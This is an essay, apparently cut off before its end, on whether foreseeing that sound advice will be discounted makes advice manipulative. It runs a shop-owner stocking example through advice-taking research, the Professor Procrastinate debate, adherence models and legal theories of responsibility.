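# When foreseeing that advice will be ignored becomes manipulation

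## What is the problem with advice that is expected to fail?

People who give advice often expect the listener not to follow it. A doctor who tells a heavy smoker to quit usually knows from experience that the patient will probably keep smoking, and a lawyer may urge a client to settle while already preparing for trial. We don't blame them for this. But if an advisor would gain from the listener's failure, they can give sound advice, correctly predict that the listener will ignore it, and get everything they would have gotten by lying. This raises the questions of whether the advisor caused or intended the failure, and whether the advice was a form of manipulation. Moral philosophers and lawyers have long worked on parts of this problem. Developers of AI systems now face it too, since a system that advises people may also come to predict what they do with the advice.

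### The shop owner's order

Suppose a shop owner is deciding how many units of a product to order for the week. The owner guesses that customers will want 40, but they will want 60. An advisor knows the true figure and says "60". The owner always averages advice with their own guess, and so orders 50. A rival shop sells the missing 10 units, and the advisor owns a share in the rival.

Everything the advisor said was true, and nothing stopped the owner from ordering 60. But an advisor who knows the owner's habit can work out before speaking that the owner will order 50 if told "60". The share in the rival gives this advisor a stake in failure, meaning anything the advisor gains if the listener does badly.

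How much the rival gains depends on how the owner responds to the advice. This owner discounts it, moving only part of the way towards it, and loses 10 sales. An owner who ignores it orders 40 and loses 20. A third owner has heard about the advisor's share in the rival and concludes that the advisor must want the shop stuck with unsold stock. That owner reverses the advice, cuts the order to 35, say, and loses 25.

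It helps to compare each result with what silence would have done. Had the advisor kept quiet, the order would have stayed at 40. Discounted advice therefore did the owner some good, since it halved the shortage, and ignored advice made no difference at all. Only the owner who reversed the advice would have been better off without it. So a complaint about the discounted or ignored "60" has to rest on something the advisor left out, and there was something to leave out. The advisor could have explained where the figure came from and added that splitting the difference, as the owner always does, would leave the shelf empty before the week was over. That would have been a more effective honest message: something true that would have made the failure less likely. (Saying "80" would have produced an order of exactly 60, but 80 is false, and how far an advisor may go in anticipating a discount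 is a puzzle of its own.)

The advisor can also vary while the words stay the same. The first advisor has never dealt with this owner and assumes that the order will be 60. The second knows the owner's habit and foresees the shortage, but has no share in the rival and gains nothing. The third has the share and foresees the shortage, but would have said the same without the share, because this advisor gives everybody only the figure. The fourth thought of adding the warning about splitting the difference, realised that the owner might listen, and said only "60" so that the shop would run short.

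All four advisors give the same true number to the same person, and the same ten sales are lost. Nobody could tell the advisors apart from a recording of the conversation. The advisor who gives everybody the bare figure and the one who held back the warning also have the same prediction and the same stake. They differ in why they chose their words and in what they would have said without that stake. Most people will want to judge these two differently, but it is surprisingly hard to say on what grounds.

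### Responsible, intending, manipulating

Part of the problem is that people easily confuse three accusations that need different facts to support them: that the advisor is partly responsible for the shortage, that they intended it, and that they manipulated the owner.

Foresight is expecting an outcome of one's conduct, whether or not one aims at it. Intention is aiming at an outcome, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A dentist foresees that the drill will hurt but does not intend the pain. An omission is a failure to do something one could have done, such as adding a clearer warning. Manipulation is, roughly, influence on a person's choices that is neither force nor honest reasoning, but philosophers dispute the exact definition, including whether a true statement can ever be manipulative.

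Responsibility has the weakest requirements. An advisor who foresaw the shortage but did not bother with the extra sentence seems partly responsible for the result, even with nothing to gain and no wish to see the shop run out, and more so if the owner was paying for the advice. Even an advisor who foresaw nothing might deserve some blame if a glance at past orders would have revealed the owner's habit. However, the owner heard the right number and freely decided to order less. A free decision that comes between one person's conduct and the harm is an intervening choice, and people disagree about how much it reduces the advisor's responsibility.

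Intention is a narrower charge. The advisor who held back the warning so that the shop would run short intended the shortage, as a means to the rival's sales. The advisor who gives everybody the bare figure did not intend it, even if the money was welcome, because someone can be pleased by an outcome without aiming at it. One rough check is to ask whether the advisor's plan would have failed if the owner had surprised everyone and ordered 60. The plan of the advisor who held back the warning would have failed, while the other advisor had no plan that the order could upset.

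Intending that advice fail does not seem to be enough for manipulation. Suppose the scheming advisor meets the owner who ignores all advice. The owner would have ordered 40 with or without the conversation. The advisor wanted a shortage and got one, but it is hard to point to any influence on the owner's choice, and manipulation without influence sounds close to a contradiction. An advisor who says "60" to the distrustful owner because the owner will then order 35 is a much better candidate, since this advisor uses the true number to bring about the low order. Manipulation also does not require that anyone intend a failure. An advisor who invents a street festival to scare the owner into ordering 60 has manipulated the owner, even though the owner has a good week as a result.

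### How far people follow advice

In the example the owner's habit is a stipulation. Whether a real advisor could reasonably make such a prediction is an empirical matter, and psychologists have studied it for decades with what they call the judge-advisor system. A participant, the "judge", estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate, and may then revise. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, traces the set-up to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley, who wanted to isolate the effect of the advice itself from the rest of the social encounter. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

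weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

For the shop owner, the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. Ignored advice has a weight of 0, and fully adopted advice has a weight of 1. For the distrustful owner who cuts the order to 35, the weight is −0.25.

Studies generally find that people give too little weight to other people's estimates. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. An owner who behaved like the average participant would order about 48 units. People moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for high quality. The pooled data showed signs of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

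The benchmark in this literature is to move 50% of the way toward the advice, because the average of two independent, imperfect estimates usually beats a single one. By that standard the shop owner is behaving sensibly, and better than most people. The rule fails here only because the advisor's figure happens to be exactly right. Moving halfway is also a realistic response to a sales forecast. Bailey and colleagues found that participants who knew nothing informative about the advisor moved 55% of the way on uncertain or subjective quantities, against 35% on quantities with one definite answer. In the three experiments in their pool that concerned coffee sales, the weight on advice ranged from 0.51 to 0.68.

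It is less settled why people discount advice. Treffenstädt describes two main explanations. One is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate and can only guess at the reasons behind someone else's. The other is that they wrongly believe their own judgment is better. People still discount advice when it comes from experts and when they get feedback on performance.

An advisor who has read this research and gives an honest number will therefore nearly always expect the listener to move only part of the way toward it. If foresight alone made advice manipulative, almost every honest estimate from a well-informed advisor would be manipulative, which cannot be right. But the experiments show little about advisors, because in many of them the "advisor" was a list of computer-generated numbers, with no expectations and no stake in the outcome.

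Individual responses to advice also vary around the average. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) split more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies into cases where people declined the advice, adopted it fully or compromised. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. An advisor can therefore be confident that a typical listener will order fewer than 60, but much less confident about how many they will order, unless the advisor knows the person. Where the pattern is stable, an advisor can plan around it, as the advisor modeled in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) does. In that paper's forecasting experiment with 69 people, participants who saw two AI recommendations still kept about a third of the weight on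 their own first guess. With that weighting, two AI systems that both recommended 60 would bring the shop owner's order to about 53.

Something close to the running example happens in real shops. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* studies perishable goods at an upmarket European chain where staff could override the orders an automated system proposed. It reports that staff cut 1,370 of 9,361 proposals (15%) when the product had not recently run out and 410 of 1,982 (21%) when it had, although one would expect the reverse. The proposed explanation is censorship bias, in which people mistake last week's sales for last week's demand and forget the customers who left empty-handed. The shop owner who ordered 50 and sold 50 could easily conclude that demand was 50. Cutting the order after a stockout also made another stockout more likely, so an advisor with a share in the rival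 might profit from the same mistake more than once. Still, staff left more than three quarters of the proposals alone in both situations, so a prediction that they would cut any particular order would usually have been wrong.

There is less evidence that people do the opposite of what an advisor recommends. In *Reactance to Recommendations*, Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) asked 130 students to choose among four granola bars, two of them clearly better than the others. When a health magazine recommended one of the good bars, 70.6% of the students chose it. When the magazine recommended against the same bar, 92.9% did. The same recommendations from a stranger in a shopping mall made almost no difference. Each group had only about sixteen students, but follow-up experiments found a similar backlash. The cause also differs from the one in the shop example. The students had no reason to suspect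 the magazine's motives, and the researchers attribute the effect to reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be restricting their freedom to choose. An advisor who counts on a listener's distrust to reverse the advice would need to know that listener well.

In most of this research, the advice is a bare number or a one-line recommendation. Advice given in conversation could work differently, and the recent evidence on conversations with AI models is mixed. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a real lottery for £97 and asked them how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, some chatted live with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The team recruited 600 people, 150 of them to serve as human advisors, and analysed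 572. Average donations were £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Participants rated the AI as clearly more trustworthy than the human advisors (5.64 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale) and its advice as more convincing.

This does not quite show that people ignored good advice. There was often little advice to follow or resist, because the advisors mostly endorsed what the listener already planned to do. 87% of the AI advisors and 47% of the human ones affirmed the plan, and outright challenges were rare. When advisors did name a sum, the averages were nearly identical, at £36.7 from the AI and £35.9 from humans. The result is also compatible with a modest effect, since the gap between the AI group and the group without advice was £4.6. Listeners who felt that the advisor agreed with them also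 rated the advisor as less manipulative, whether it was human or AI, so people may not be able to tell reliably whether they have been manipulated.

Other studies find that people do act on what AI models tell them, or report that they do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute trial with 2,302 people, most of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who did said they had followed its advice. But so did 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted with it about their hobbies, which suggests that people overstate how much they follow advice. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, real money depended on the choice.

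Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how often an AI assistant changed people's minds. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with a GPT-4.5 assistant and learned the correct answer after each one. For some students, the assistant argued for the wrong answer on the first four. On the fifth question, chosen because the student felt unsure about it, the assistant still persuaded 61% of that group, compared with about 40% expected by chance. In a version without feedback, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time. An advisor who assumed that listeners like these would disregard a confident AI model would be mistaken, so a prediction that advice will fail needs some evidence about the listener and the kind of decision.

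The students noticed when the assistant was unreliable but could not work out why. On a seven-point scale, those with the consistently wrong assistant rated honest error at 5.7 and deliberate instruction to mislead at 5.9 as explanations, although the second was the true one. The shop owner would have even less evidence, because the advisor's number was correct.

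## What should an advisor say to someone who will not follow the best advice?

An advisor who predicts that a listener will not follow the best advice can give it anyway and leave the decision to the listener, or recommend something less good that the listener will carry out. For about fifty years, moral philosophers have worked on the closely related question of whether people should take their own future failings into account when they decide what to do.

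### Professor Procrastinate

The usual example is Professor Procrastinate, whom Holly Smith invented in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. In Jackson and Pargetter's version, an editor invites the professor to review a book. His best option is to accept and write the review. The second best is to decline, so that the editor can ask somebody else. The worst is to accept and never write it, and this is what would happen if he accepted. He would be able to write the review but would keep putting it off.

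Actualists think that Procrastinate ought to decline, because they hold that what a person ought to do now depends on what would happen afterwards, including what that person would later freely choose. Possibilists think that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of actions he could perform, whether or not he would complete it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) points out, the two sides can agree about everything he is able to do. They disagree about which of those abilities affect what he ought to do today.

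The main objection to possibilism is that someone who acts on it can bring about the worst result. Procrastinate accepts, as possibilists think he should, and never writes the review. On their view, he should accept even if somebody will die when the review fails to arrive. Possibilists usually reply by separating unconditional from conditional obligations. Procrastinate ought unconditionally to accept and write, but given that he won't write, he ought to decline.

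The objection is stronger where only the person's own interests are at stake. Christopher Woodard imagines a nervous flyer who would do best to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but who would buy the ticket and then stay at home. It is hard to believe that she should buy it. The shop owner's order is also a matter of self-interest, so the flyer's case is closer to ordinary business advice than the professor's is. However, the Encyclopedia notes that intuitions about such cases are mixed.

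Actualism has the opposite problem, since it seems to let people escape obligations by having a bad character. Procrastinate has no duty to accept the review because he wouldn't write it. The philosopher Doug Portmore gives the example of Tony, who will later beat his son badly unless he lets off steam now by slapping Valerie. Actualism appears to imply that Tony ought to slap her, even though he could refrain from hitting anyone. Richard Chappell defends actualism in *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009), replying that Tony can now choose only whether to slap Valerie. He will face a separate choice about his son later, so he can't choose now to hit nobody. If Tony could get rid of his temper right now, actualism would require him to do that instead.

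Jackson and Pargetter's view also raises a puzzle about consistency, because they accept both that Procrastinate ought to decline and that he ought to accept and then write, and he cannot do both. They reply, in a passage quoted in Chappell's *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought. If he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that accepting leads to no review, so he would no longer have any reason to decline. Their view has the odd consequence that "he ought to accept and write" does not imply "he ought to accept".

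### Advising somebody else

Critics of possibilism have used advice as evidence against it. Suppose Procrastinate asks a friend whether to take on the review, and the friend knows that Procrastinate would never write it. Surely the friend should tell him to decline. The critics argue that if this is the right advice, then Procrastinate ought to decline.

Possibilists can accept the premise but reject the conclusion. Advising is the friend's act, so the friend should choose the best of the friend's own options, which don't include writing the review. Portmore accordingly holds that what we ought to advise Procrastinate to do can differ from what Procrastinate ought to do. Fred Feldman goes further and accepts that the best advice is sometimes false. He imagines a child who always does the opposite of what adults say. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we obviously shouldn't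 tell the child to turn right. The shop owner who cuts the order to 35 on hearing "60" is a milder case. Augustine had already worried about a traveller who would disbelieve a true warning about robbers.

Chappell also accepts that a bystander may have reason to give insincere advice when it would lead to better results. He therefore thinks we should judge what Procrastinate ought to do by what a well-meaning bystander would want to happen, rather than by what the bystander would advise. Anyone familiar with Procrastinate's record would be exasperated to see him accept. A well-meaning advisor usually hopes for what they recommend, but the advisor with a share in the rival shop can recommend an order of 60 while hoping for one of 50.

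So the two camps disagree about Procrastinate but largely agree about his advisor. This matters for an advisor who says "60", watches the owner order 50, and explains that the owner could have followed the advice. Possibilism does not support that explanation, even though it sounds possibilist. Possibilists set aside predictions about the agent's own later free choices, but the agent here is the advisor, and the order is the owner's choice. When choosing what to say, the advisor therefore has to take the owner's habit of averaging as a given fact about the world.

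The owner's behaviour is an unusual fact, though, because it can depend on what the advisor says. Portmore complained that Tony's gloomy prediction about himself is true only because Tony has given in to it, and Chappell replied that, if so, Tony should stop giving in. The same applies to advice. "The owner will order 50" is a prediction about the response to one message, and it doesn't excuse the advisor if another message would have led to a better order. An advisor who takes the owner's behaviour seriously has to predict how the owner would respond to each possible message.

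Agreement that false advice can be best also depends on assuming that people should produce the best available outcome. Participants in this debate generally write as if this were true, mostly to keep the examples simple. Someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself can agree that the advisor should anticipate how the person will respond, but still refuse to say anything false and look instead for the true message with the best results.

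An obvious candidate for Procrastinate borrows the possibilists' own distinction: "You should accept and write it. If you aren't going to write it, decline." Actualists and possibilists can both endorse this, and it leaves the decision with him. But Procrastinate may sincerely believe that he will write the review, and his friend might then have to add that he said the same about the last three reviews. That is less pleasant to hear, and it carries the risk Portmore had in mind, because Procrastinate could use his friend's low expectations as an excuse for failing.

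### When people follow only part of a plan

Researchers in operations management have reached a similar problem by a different route. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, consider a person who makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation in which the next one arises. An advisor supplies a rule for what to do in each situation. At every step the person follows the rule with some probability θ (the adherence level) and otherwise falls back on old habits:

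what the person does = θ × recommended rule + (1 − θ) × old habits

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that following a rule only some of the time, and habit otherwise, can lead to worse results than following either one throughout. In their example, a doctor can give the usual treatment, which leads to a good outcome, or a new one, which is slightly better if the doctor also follows the advice about what to do next. But the doctor has no experience with patients on the new treatment, and the habits that work well elsewhere lead to a bad outcome here.

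In the numerical version, the old habits are worth 0.5 and the recommended rule, if the doctor follows it completely, is worth 0.55. If the doctor follows half of the recommendations, the formula gives 0.275, and at 90% it gives 0.455, both less than if the advisor had said nothing. The advice does better than silence only when the doctor follows more than 95% of it. Someone who starts the new treatment and then falls back on habit is in the same position as Procrastinate after he has accepted the review, because doing only the first half of the best plan leads to the worst outcome.

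At any adherence level below 100%, recommending the ideal rule can, in the worst case, leave the person worse off than no advice, with no upper limit on the loss. The losses in simulated examples are smaller. In a problem about when to repair an ageing machine, an operator whose habit is never to repair it loses up to 13.34% of the achievable return if the advisor ignores partial adherence, but nothing once adherence reaches 88%. In a problem about drug doses, the loss reaches 6.52% if the doctor's habit is to prescribe the low dose, but is close to zero if the habit is to prescribe the high dose. An advisor therefore needs to know both how often the listener will depart from the advice and what they will do instead.

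If the advisor adjusts the rule to the listener, the advice is never worse than silence, and it gets better the more the listener follows it. When the advisor is unsure how much the listener will follow, it is safest to assume the least adherence that is plausible. This amounts to an actualist policy, because the recommendation accounts for the listener's probable lapses.

An advisor doesn't need to make this adjustment for a listener who follows either all of the advice or none of it. Suppose that Procrastinate, on hearing "accept and write", will either do both or decline. His friend has no reason to recommend anything else, because the advice only matters if he follows it, and then he follows all of it. If he follows the advice with probability θ, the expected result is θ times the value of the recommended rule plus (1 − θ) times the value of his old habits. This is largest when the friend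 recommends the best rule. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that a person who worries about consistency might behave this way. Adherence also doesn't change the best advice when a person's decisions don't affect each other, such as those of a doctor seeing unrelated patients.

The shop's weekly order looks like a separate decision of this kind, but it doesn't follow that the advisor should just say "60". Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's listener follows a recommendation some of the time, whereas the shop owner always moves part of the way toward it. If the owner flipped a coin between the advice and the original guess, exaggerating would be pointless, since the owner would order the exaggerated amount half the time. An owner who averages the two never orders the exaggerated amount, so the advisor is tempted to exaggerate.

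### Saying 60 or saying 80

Liu and Sinchaisri model an advisor who faces this kind of listener. The listener starts with a guess, hears a number, and combines the two according to how reliable each seems. The advisor knows how the listener does this and has a target, the decision they want the listener to end up making. If the listener consults nobody else, and w is the weight on the advice relative to the listener's own guess, then:

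decision = (guess + w × advice) / (1 + w)

best advice = target + (target − guess) / w

The shop owner gives the two numbers equal weight, so w is 1 and the order is (40 + advice) / 2. A helpful advisor who wants the correct order of 60 must give a false number, 60 + 20 = 80. An advisor who wants the shop to run short with an order of 50 can give the true number, 50 + 10 = 60.

Liu and Sinchaisri's mathematics works the same way whether or not the advisor is trying to help. The target can be the truth, an imperfect estimate of it, or whatever serves the advisor's strategic interest. An advisor with a share in the rival might target an order of 50, even though silence would have kept it at 40 and produced a bigger shortage, because an advisor who says nothing earns no fee and one who names a low figure might have to explain it later. Saying "60" keeps the client and would pass any audit. It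 is also exactly what an honest advisor who had never heard of discounting would say. Experimenters have directly tested whether real advisors make this calculation.

The case for saying "80" depends heavily on the prediction being right. The table shows what different owners would order when customers will want 60.

| How the owner treats advice | Order after "60" | Order after "80" |
|---|---|---|
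| Ignores it | 40 | 40 |
| Moves 39% of the way, the average across published experiments | 48 | 56 |
| Averages it with the original guess | 50 | 60 |
| Follows it fully | 60 | 80 |
| Cuts the order out of distrust, by a quarter of the gap | 35 | 30 |

The exaggeration helps owners who compromise. But it leaves the owner who trusts the advisor completely with 20 unsold units, which seems unfair, and it also leaves the distrustful owner worse off.

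Inflating the number also works only as long as the owner takes it at face value. Liu and Sinchaisri assume that the listener does not try to decode the advice. If the owner works out what the advisor is doing, reads "80" as 60, and then averages as usual, the order falls back to 50. To get it back to 60, the advisor would have to say 120, and 200 if the owner caught on again. Before long the numbers would mean nothing to anyone who hadn't followed the history, and a new employee might take one literally.

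The model mainly concerns a listener who may also ask a personal AI assistant for a second opinion. This possibility leads the advisor to give a number further from the truth. If the shop owner always consulted an assistant that said 45, and gave all three numbers equal weight, the advisor would have to say 95 to produce an order of 60. If the owner consulted it only half the time, the advisor's best number would be about 85, and the order would be slightly too low when the owner had asked the assistant and slightly too high otherwise. This error is largest when consultation is neither rare nor certain.

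Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simple version of this on their 69 participants, who played city managers making forecasts as part of a university course. In some rounds, the researchers adjusted one system's recommendation, without telling participants, so that its error was equal and opposite to the other system's. The average error was 24.9 in those rounds and 30.3 in comparable rounds with unadjusted advice. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 15.4 points better to 4.5 points worse, so the adjustment may have had no effect. Averaging the two recommendations would have given the exact answer, but participants held on to part of their own first guess and did not trust the two systems equally.

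The experiment also shows how hard it would be to choose the right exaggeration. When participants saw only the "enterprise" system's advice, the weight they gave it was 0.65 by one reasonable method and 0.38 by another. With the shop owner, an advisor would have to say 71 based on the first estimate and 93 based on the second.

### Telling the owner about the averaging

The advisor has to choose between 60 and 80 because they can give only a number. In most conversations an advisor can truthfully say more, for instance: "You will sell 60. If you split the difference with your own guess, as you usually do, you will order 50 and run out." The advisor could even mention the 80 openly, by saying that an owner who insists on averaging should average 40 with 80. An owner who understands why this works could just as well order 60.

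Telling the owner "don't average this time" is the more effective honest message, and if it works it removes the dilemma. But the owner has reason to be sceptical, because every advisor would like listeners to stop discounting, including advisors who are wrong. Averaging is usually a good policy, and the warning alone gives the owner no more grounds for confidence than "60" did. The advisor needs to support it with evidence that would be harder to offer if the figure were wrong, such as the advance orders it came from or the advisor's record over the past year.

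How an advisor can help depends on why the listener discounts the advice. If the owner cannot see the reasons behind the figure, the advisor can explain them. If the owner has too much faith in their own guesses, a list of past guesses next to actual demand might help more. An owner who distrusts the advisor for holding a share in the rival is harder to reach, because insisting makes the advisor look more suspicious. That owner needs a way to check the number without trusting the advisor, perhaps by asking a supplier. If there is no way to check it, saying nothing may be kindest.

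Experience alone may not correct the owner either, because sales of 50 look like demand for 50. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite theoretical work by de Véricourt and Gurkan on a related problem: a decision maker who sees how good a machine's advice was only after choosing to act may keep overruling it indefinitely. An easy and honest remedy would be to suggest that staff count the customers who leave without the product. After a few weeks, the owner could use those counts to judge demand instead of taking anyone's word for it.

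Sometimes no such message exists. Procrastinate already knows that he puts things off, and a heavy smoker has heard about lung cancer. More facts won't help either of them, although conditional advice might ("if you aren't going to quit this year, at least don't smoke in the car with the children"). An advisor may also not be free to give the reason. If the figure of 60 comes from another client's confidential orders, the advisor can state it but not explain it. And a forecaster who sends one number to a thousand shops cannot know which owners will average it with their own estimates.

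Even where the message exists, it costs something. Liu and Sinchaisri consider an advisor who keeps the recommendation fixed at the target and pays to become more trusted. In the shop, with the advice fixed at the true 60, the formula gives:

shortage = 20 / (1 + w)

If the owner gives the advice and the original guess equal weight, the shop runs 10 units short. If the advisor persuades the owner to give the advice three times the weight of the guess, the shortage falls to 5, and at nine times the weight it falls to 2. Each further step requires more trust and prevents fewer lost sales, so a conscientious advisor could reasonably stop well before the shortage disappears, particularly if the next step would take an afternoon. But a sentence about averaging takes almost no time, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for an advisor who has thought of it to leave it out. Building trust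 is also honest only up to a point, because winning more confidence than the forecast deserves is another way of exaggerating.

### When the listener has heard enough

Suppose the owner has now heard the figure, where it came from and what averaging will do, and says, "I understand. I'm ordering 50." The advisor could repeat the warning, phone again in the evening or enlist the owner's business partner. Some of this might work, and the advisor could do it all without saying anything false.

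Before doing so, the advisor should consider that the owner may know something the advisor doesn't. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet review field studies in which people overrode automated recommendations, with mixed results. Warehouse workers at Alibaba packed some orders into smaller boxes than recommended because the system did not account for items that fold. In a trial at a car-parts retailer, merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time. Their changes reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but helped for products whose sales were still growing. The shop owner could have heard that roadworks will close the street on Thursday. By asking why the owner wants 50, the advisor might learn that 60 is wrong.

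The owner may also want something different. Alibaba's workers sometimes chose larger boxes than necessary, and the researchers suspect they did so to save effort. An owner who is short of cash this month might prefer missing ten sales to paying the supplier more. In that case 50 is a success for the owner, and an advisor who calls it a failure is judging it by their own goal instead of the owner's.

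But people don't have to be right, or have a good reason, to be entitled to make their own decisions. An owner who is simply being stubborn still gets to decide how to run the shop. Whether the advisor should keep pressing then depends on how the pressure would work. Telling the owner a fact they haven't considered helps them decide, and so does repeating one they misheard or seem to have forgotten. A fifth phone call adds no information, and if the owner gives in at that point, it is probably to make the calls stop. A doctor can reasonably mention smoking once at each annual check-up, because the patient's health and willingness may have changed since last year, but not five times in one appointment. An advisor can persist more when ignoring the advice would harm other people, as in Feldman's example of the child, because the listener's right to decide mainly covers their own affairs.

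The helpful exaggeration does badly by this standard. Suppose the owner wants to order 50 to save cash, but still settles on a number by averaging. An advisor who says "80" raises the order to 60 and overrules that preference without giving the owner a chance to defend it, whereas the open warning lets the owner say no.

An advisor with a share in the rival can abuse the same principle by saying "60" once, adding nothing more, and calling it respect for the owner's decision. That defence holds only if the owner has already heard what averaging will do, because someone who doesn't know that a compromise will empty the shelf has not decided to accept that result.

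## Who is responsible when someone fails after being warned?

An advisor who foresaw the empty shelf but advised ordering 60 and said nothing more still has a respectable defence. The number was right, the shop owner heard it, and nobody made the owner order 50. If advisors had to answer for whatever people did after hearing sound advice, few would risk giving any. Holding the owner responsible also means treating them as an adult, who can hardly take credit for the good weeks and blame the advisor for a bad one.

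### The free choice in between

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this defence its best-known form in *Causation in the Law*. Steward (2014), in *Causing Things and Doing Things*, quotes their reasoning at length. They start with cases where someone directly does something, such as pushing, bending or breaking an object. Causing harm less directly is similar, as long as the act needs only normal conditions to produce the harm. A walker who drops a lit cigarette in dry grass causes the fire, because dry grass and a breeze are normal in August. But if a stranger sees the smouldering patch and pours petrol on it, the fire depends on another person's intervention and no longer resembles something the walker did directly.

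Anglo-American criminal law has a similar principle, the autonomy doctrine. In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) quotes the lawyer Glanville Williams's summary of it. According to Williams, a later actor replaces the first as the responsible one if the later actor is old enough and of sound mind, is under no pressure from the first, and "has full knowledge of what he is doing".

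The shop owner clearly meets all of these conditions except perhaps the last. The owner knows the advisor's number but thinks 50 is a sensible estimate, and doesn't know that splitting the difference will send ten customers to the rival. The advisor could correctly reply that anyone who orders less than the forecast knows they might run short, but knowing about that general risk is different from knowing that one's own method is about to cause a shortage.

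Averaging also looks more like a normal condition, such as dry grass that a fire spreads through, than like an intervention, such as someone pouring petrol on the fire. People in advice experiments move only 39% of the way toward the advice on average, so an advisor who counts on some discounting is relying on normal behaviour. Hart and Honoré's own test therefore protects this advisor less than it first seems to. It protects the advisor much more if the owner knows what averaging will do and still wants 50.

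### Telling the truth with a bad end in view

Blomberg argues that someone who prompts another person's free and fully informed choice can still be to blame for the result. In his main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of Omar, a violent man who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, believing there is an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar freely does. Blomberg compares this with Stringer shooting at Mouzone himself, with the same chance of killing him. Blomberg thinks that if Stringer would be to blame for the death in that case, he is equally to blame when he gets the same result by telling Omar the truth.

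The argument relies on the principle that if someone is responsible for an act, and intended and foresaw that it would lead to an outcome in roughly the way it did, they are also responsible for the outcome. The steps between the act and the outcome don't have to be mechanical.

The objection that nothing can cause a free choice would imply that asking a stranger for directions could never cause the stranger to answer. Blomberg cites Joel Feinberg's essay "Causing Voluntary Actions" to support the view that one person can cause what another freely does. He also compares Omar to a man who holds the antidote to a poison. That man can decide whether the victim lives, but if he does nothing, the poisoner is still a cause of the death.

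Other critics point out that a causal chain breaks easily when it runs through other people. Omar might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Blomberg replies, citing Michael Zimmerman's "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility", that responsibility depends on whether the first person could foresee and intend the route to the harm. A murderer who uses an absurdly delicate machine is still a murderer if it works as planned. Blomberg also cites Zimmerman among the critics of a "pie model" of blame, which treats blame as a fixed amount, so that a larger share for Omar leaves a smaller one for Stringer. Without that model, the owner's fault in ignoring a warning needn't reduce the advisor's.

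This reasoning applies almost directly to the advisor who tells the distrustful owner "60" so that the owner will order 35. The true number causes the low order, as the advisor planned, even though the owner chooses freely. The harm is far less serious than murder, since the owner loses only ten or twenty sales.

Blomberg's account applies less well to the owner who averages, because the advice reduced the shortage and the complaint is that the advisor left out a sentence. Blomberg sets aside cases where the first person omits something. He also focuses on intended harm, adding only that reckless or negligent people can be responsible for what others do without deserving full blame. He assumes that people can be responsible for results partly outside their control, which some philosophers reject.

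### The sentence left out

Most people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. Pushing someone into a lake is worse than failing to throw them a rope. Part of the reason is that people can follow a duty never to do harm and still be mostly free to run their own lives, but preventing all the harm they could would leave them little time for anything else. The advisor who keeps quiet about averaging allows the shortage, so the charge seems less serious.

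We don't excuse everyone who merely allows something bad. Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, discusses a standard puzzle about a plant that dies because nobody waters it. It would have survived if either the neighbour or the Queen of England had watered it. Yet nobody would ordinarily say that the Queen killed the plant, and the obvious difference is that the neighbour had promised to water it.

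An advisor's role can work like the neighbour's promise. If the owner hired the advisor to help set the order, a predictably wrong order is the advisor's concern. If the owner bought only a forecast, the advisor has delivered it, and the case for expecting more is weaker. Trust can extend the role. An advisor who has spent years telling the owner "leave the numbers to me" has encouraged the owner to stop checking them, and can't suddenly claim to be responsible only for what's on the invoice.

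The effort a warning takes also matters. When it takes little, even a stranger can have a duty to give it. Someone who sees a pedestrian about to step into an open manhole should shout, whatever their job is. The warning about averaging takes one sentence. A forecaster with a thousand clients has no duty to investigate each of them, but could still print a general note about averaging at the bottom of the page.

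Failing to pass on information can make someone responsible for what a colleague does. Blomberg mentions a case from the philosopher Holly Smith in which a doctor negligently fails to tell a colleague about a new finding that the traditional treatment for premature infants has a harmful side effect. The colleague uses the treatment and it harms an infant. Smith holds the doctor blameworthy for the harm, and Blomberg adds that the doctor is also blameworthy for the colleague's use of the treatment. The colleague could have read the finding independently, just as the owner could have compared past orders with past demand, but the doctor is still blameworthy.

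The moral difference between doing and allowing can also be small. Suppose the advisor's assistant had included the warning about averaging in the report, and the advisor deleted it. Deleting it is an act, but it is hard to believe that this advisor is much worse than one who thought of the same warning and decided not to write it.

### "The owner wouldn't have listened anyway"

The advisor may accept all of this but argue that leaving out the extra sentence made no difference, because a stubborn owner would have ordered 50 anyway.

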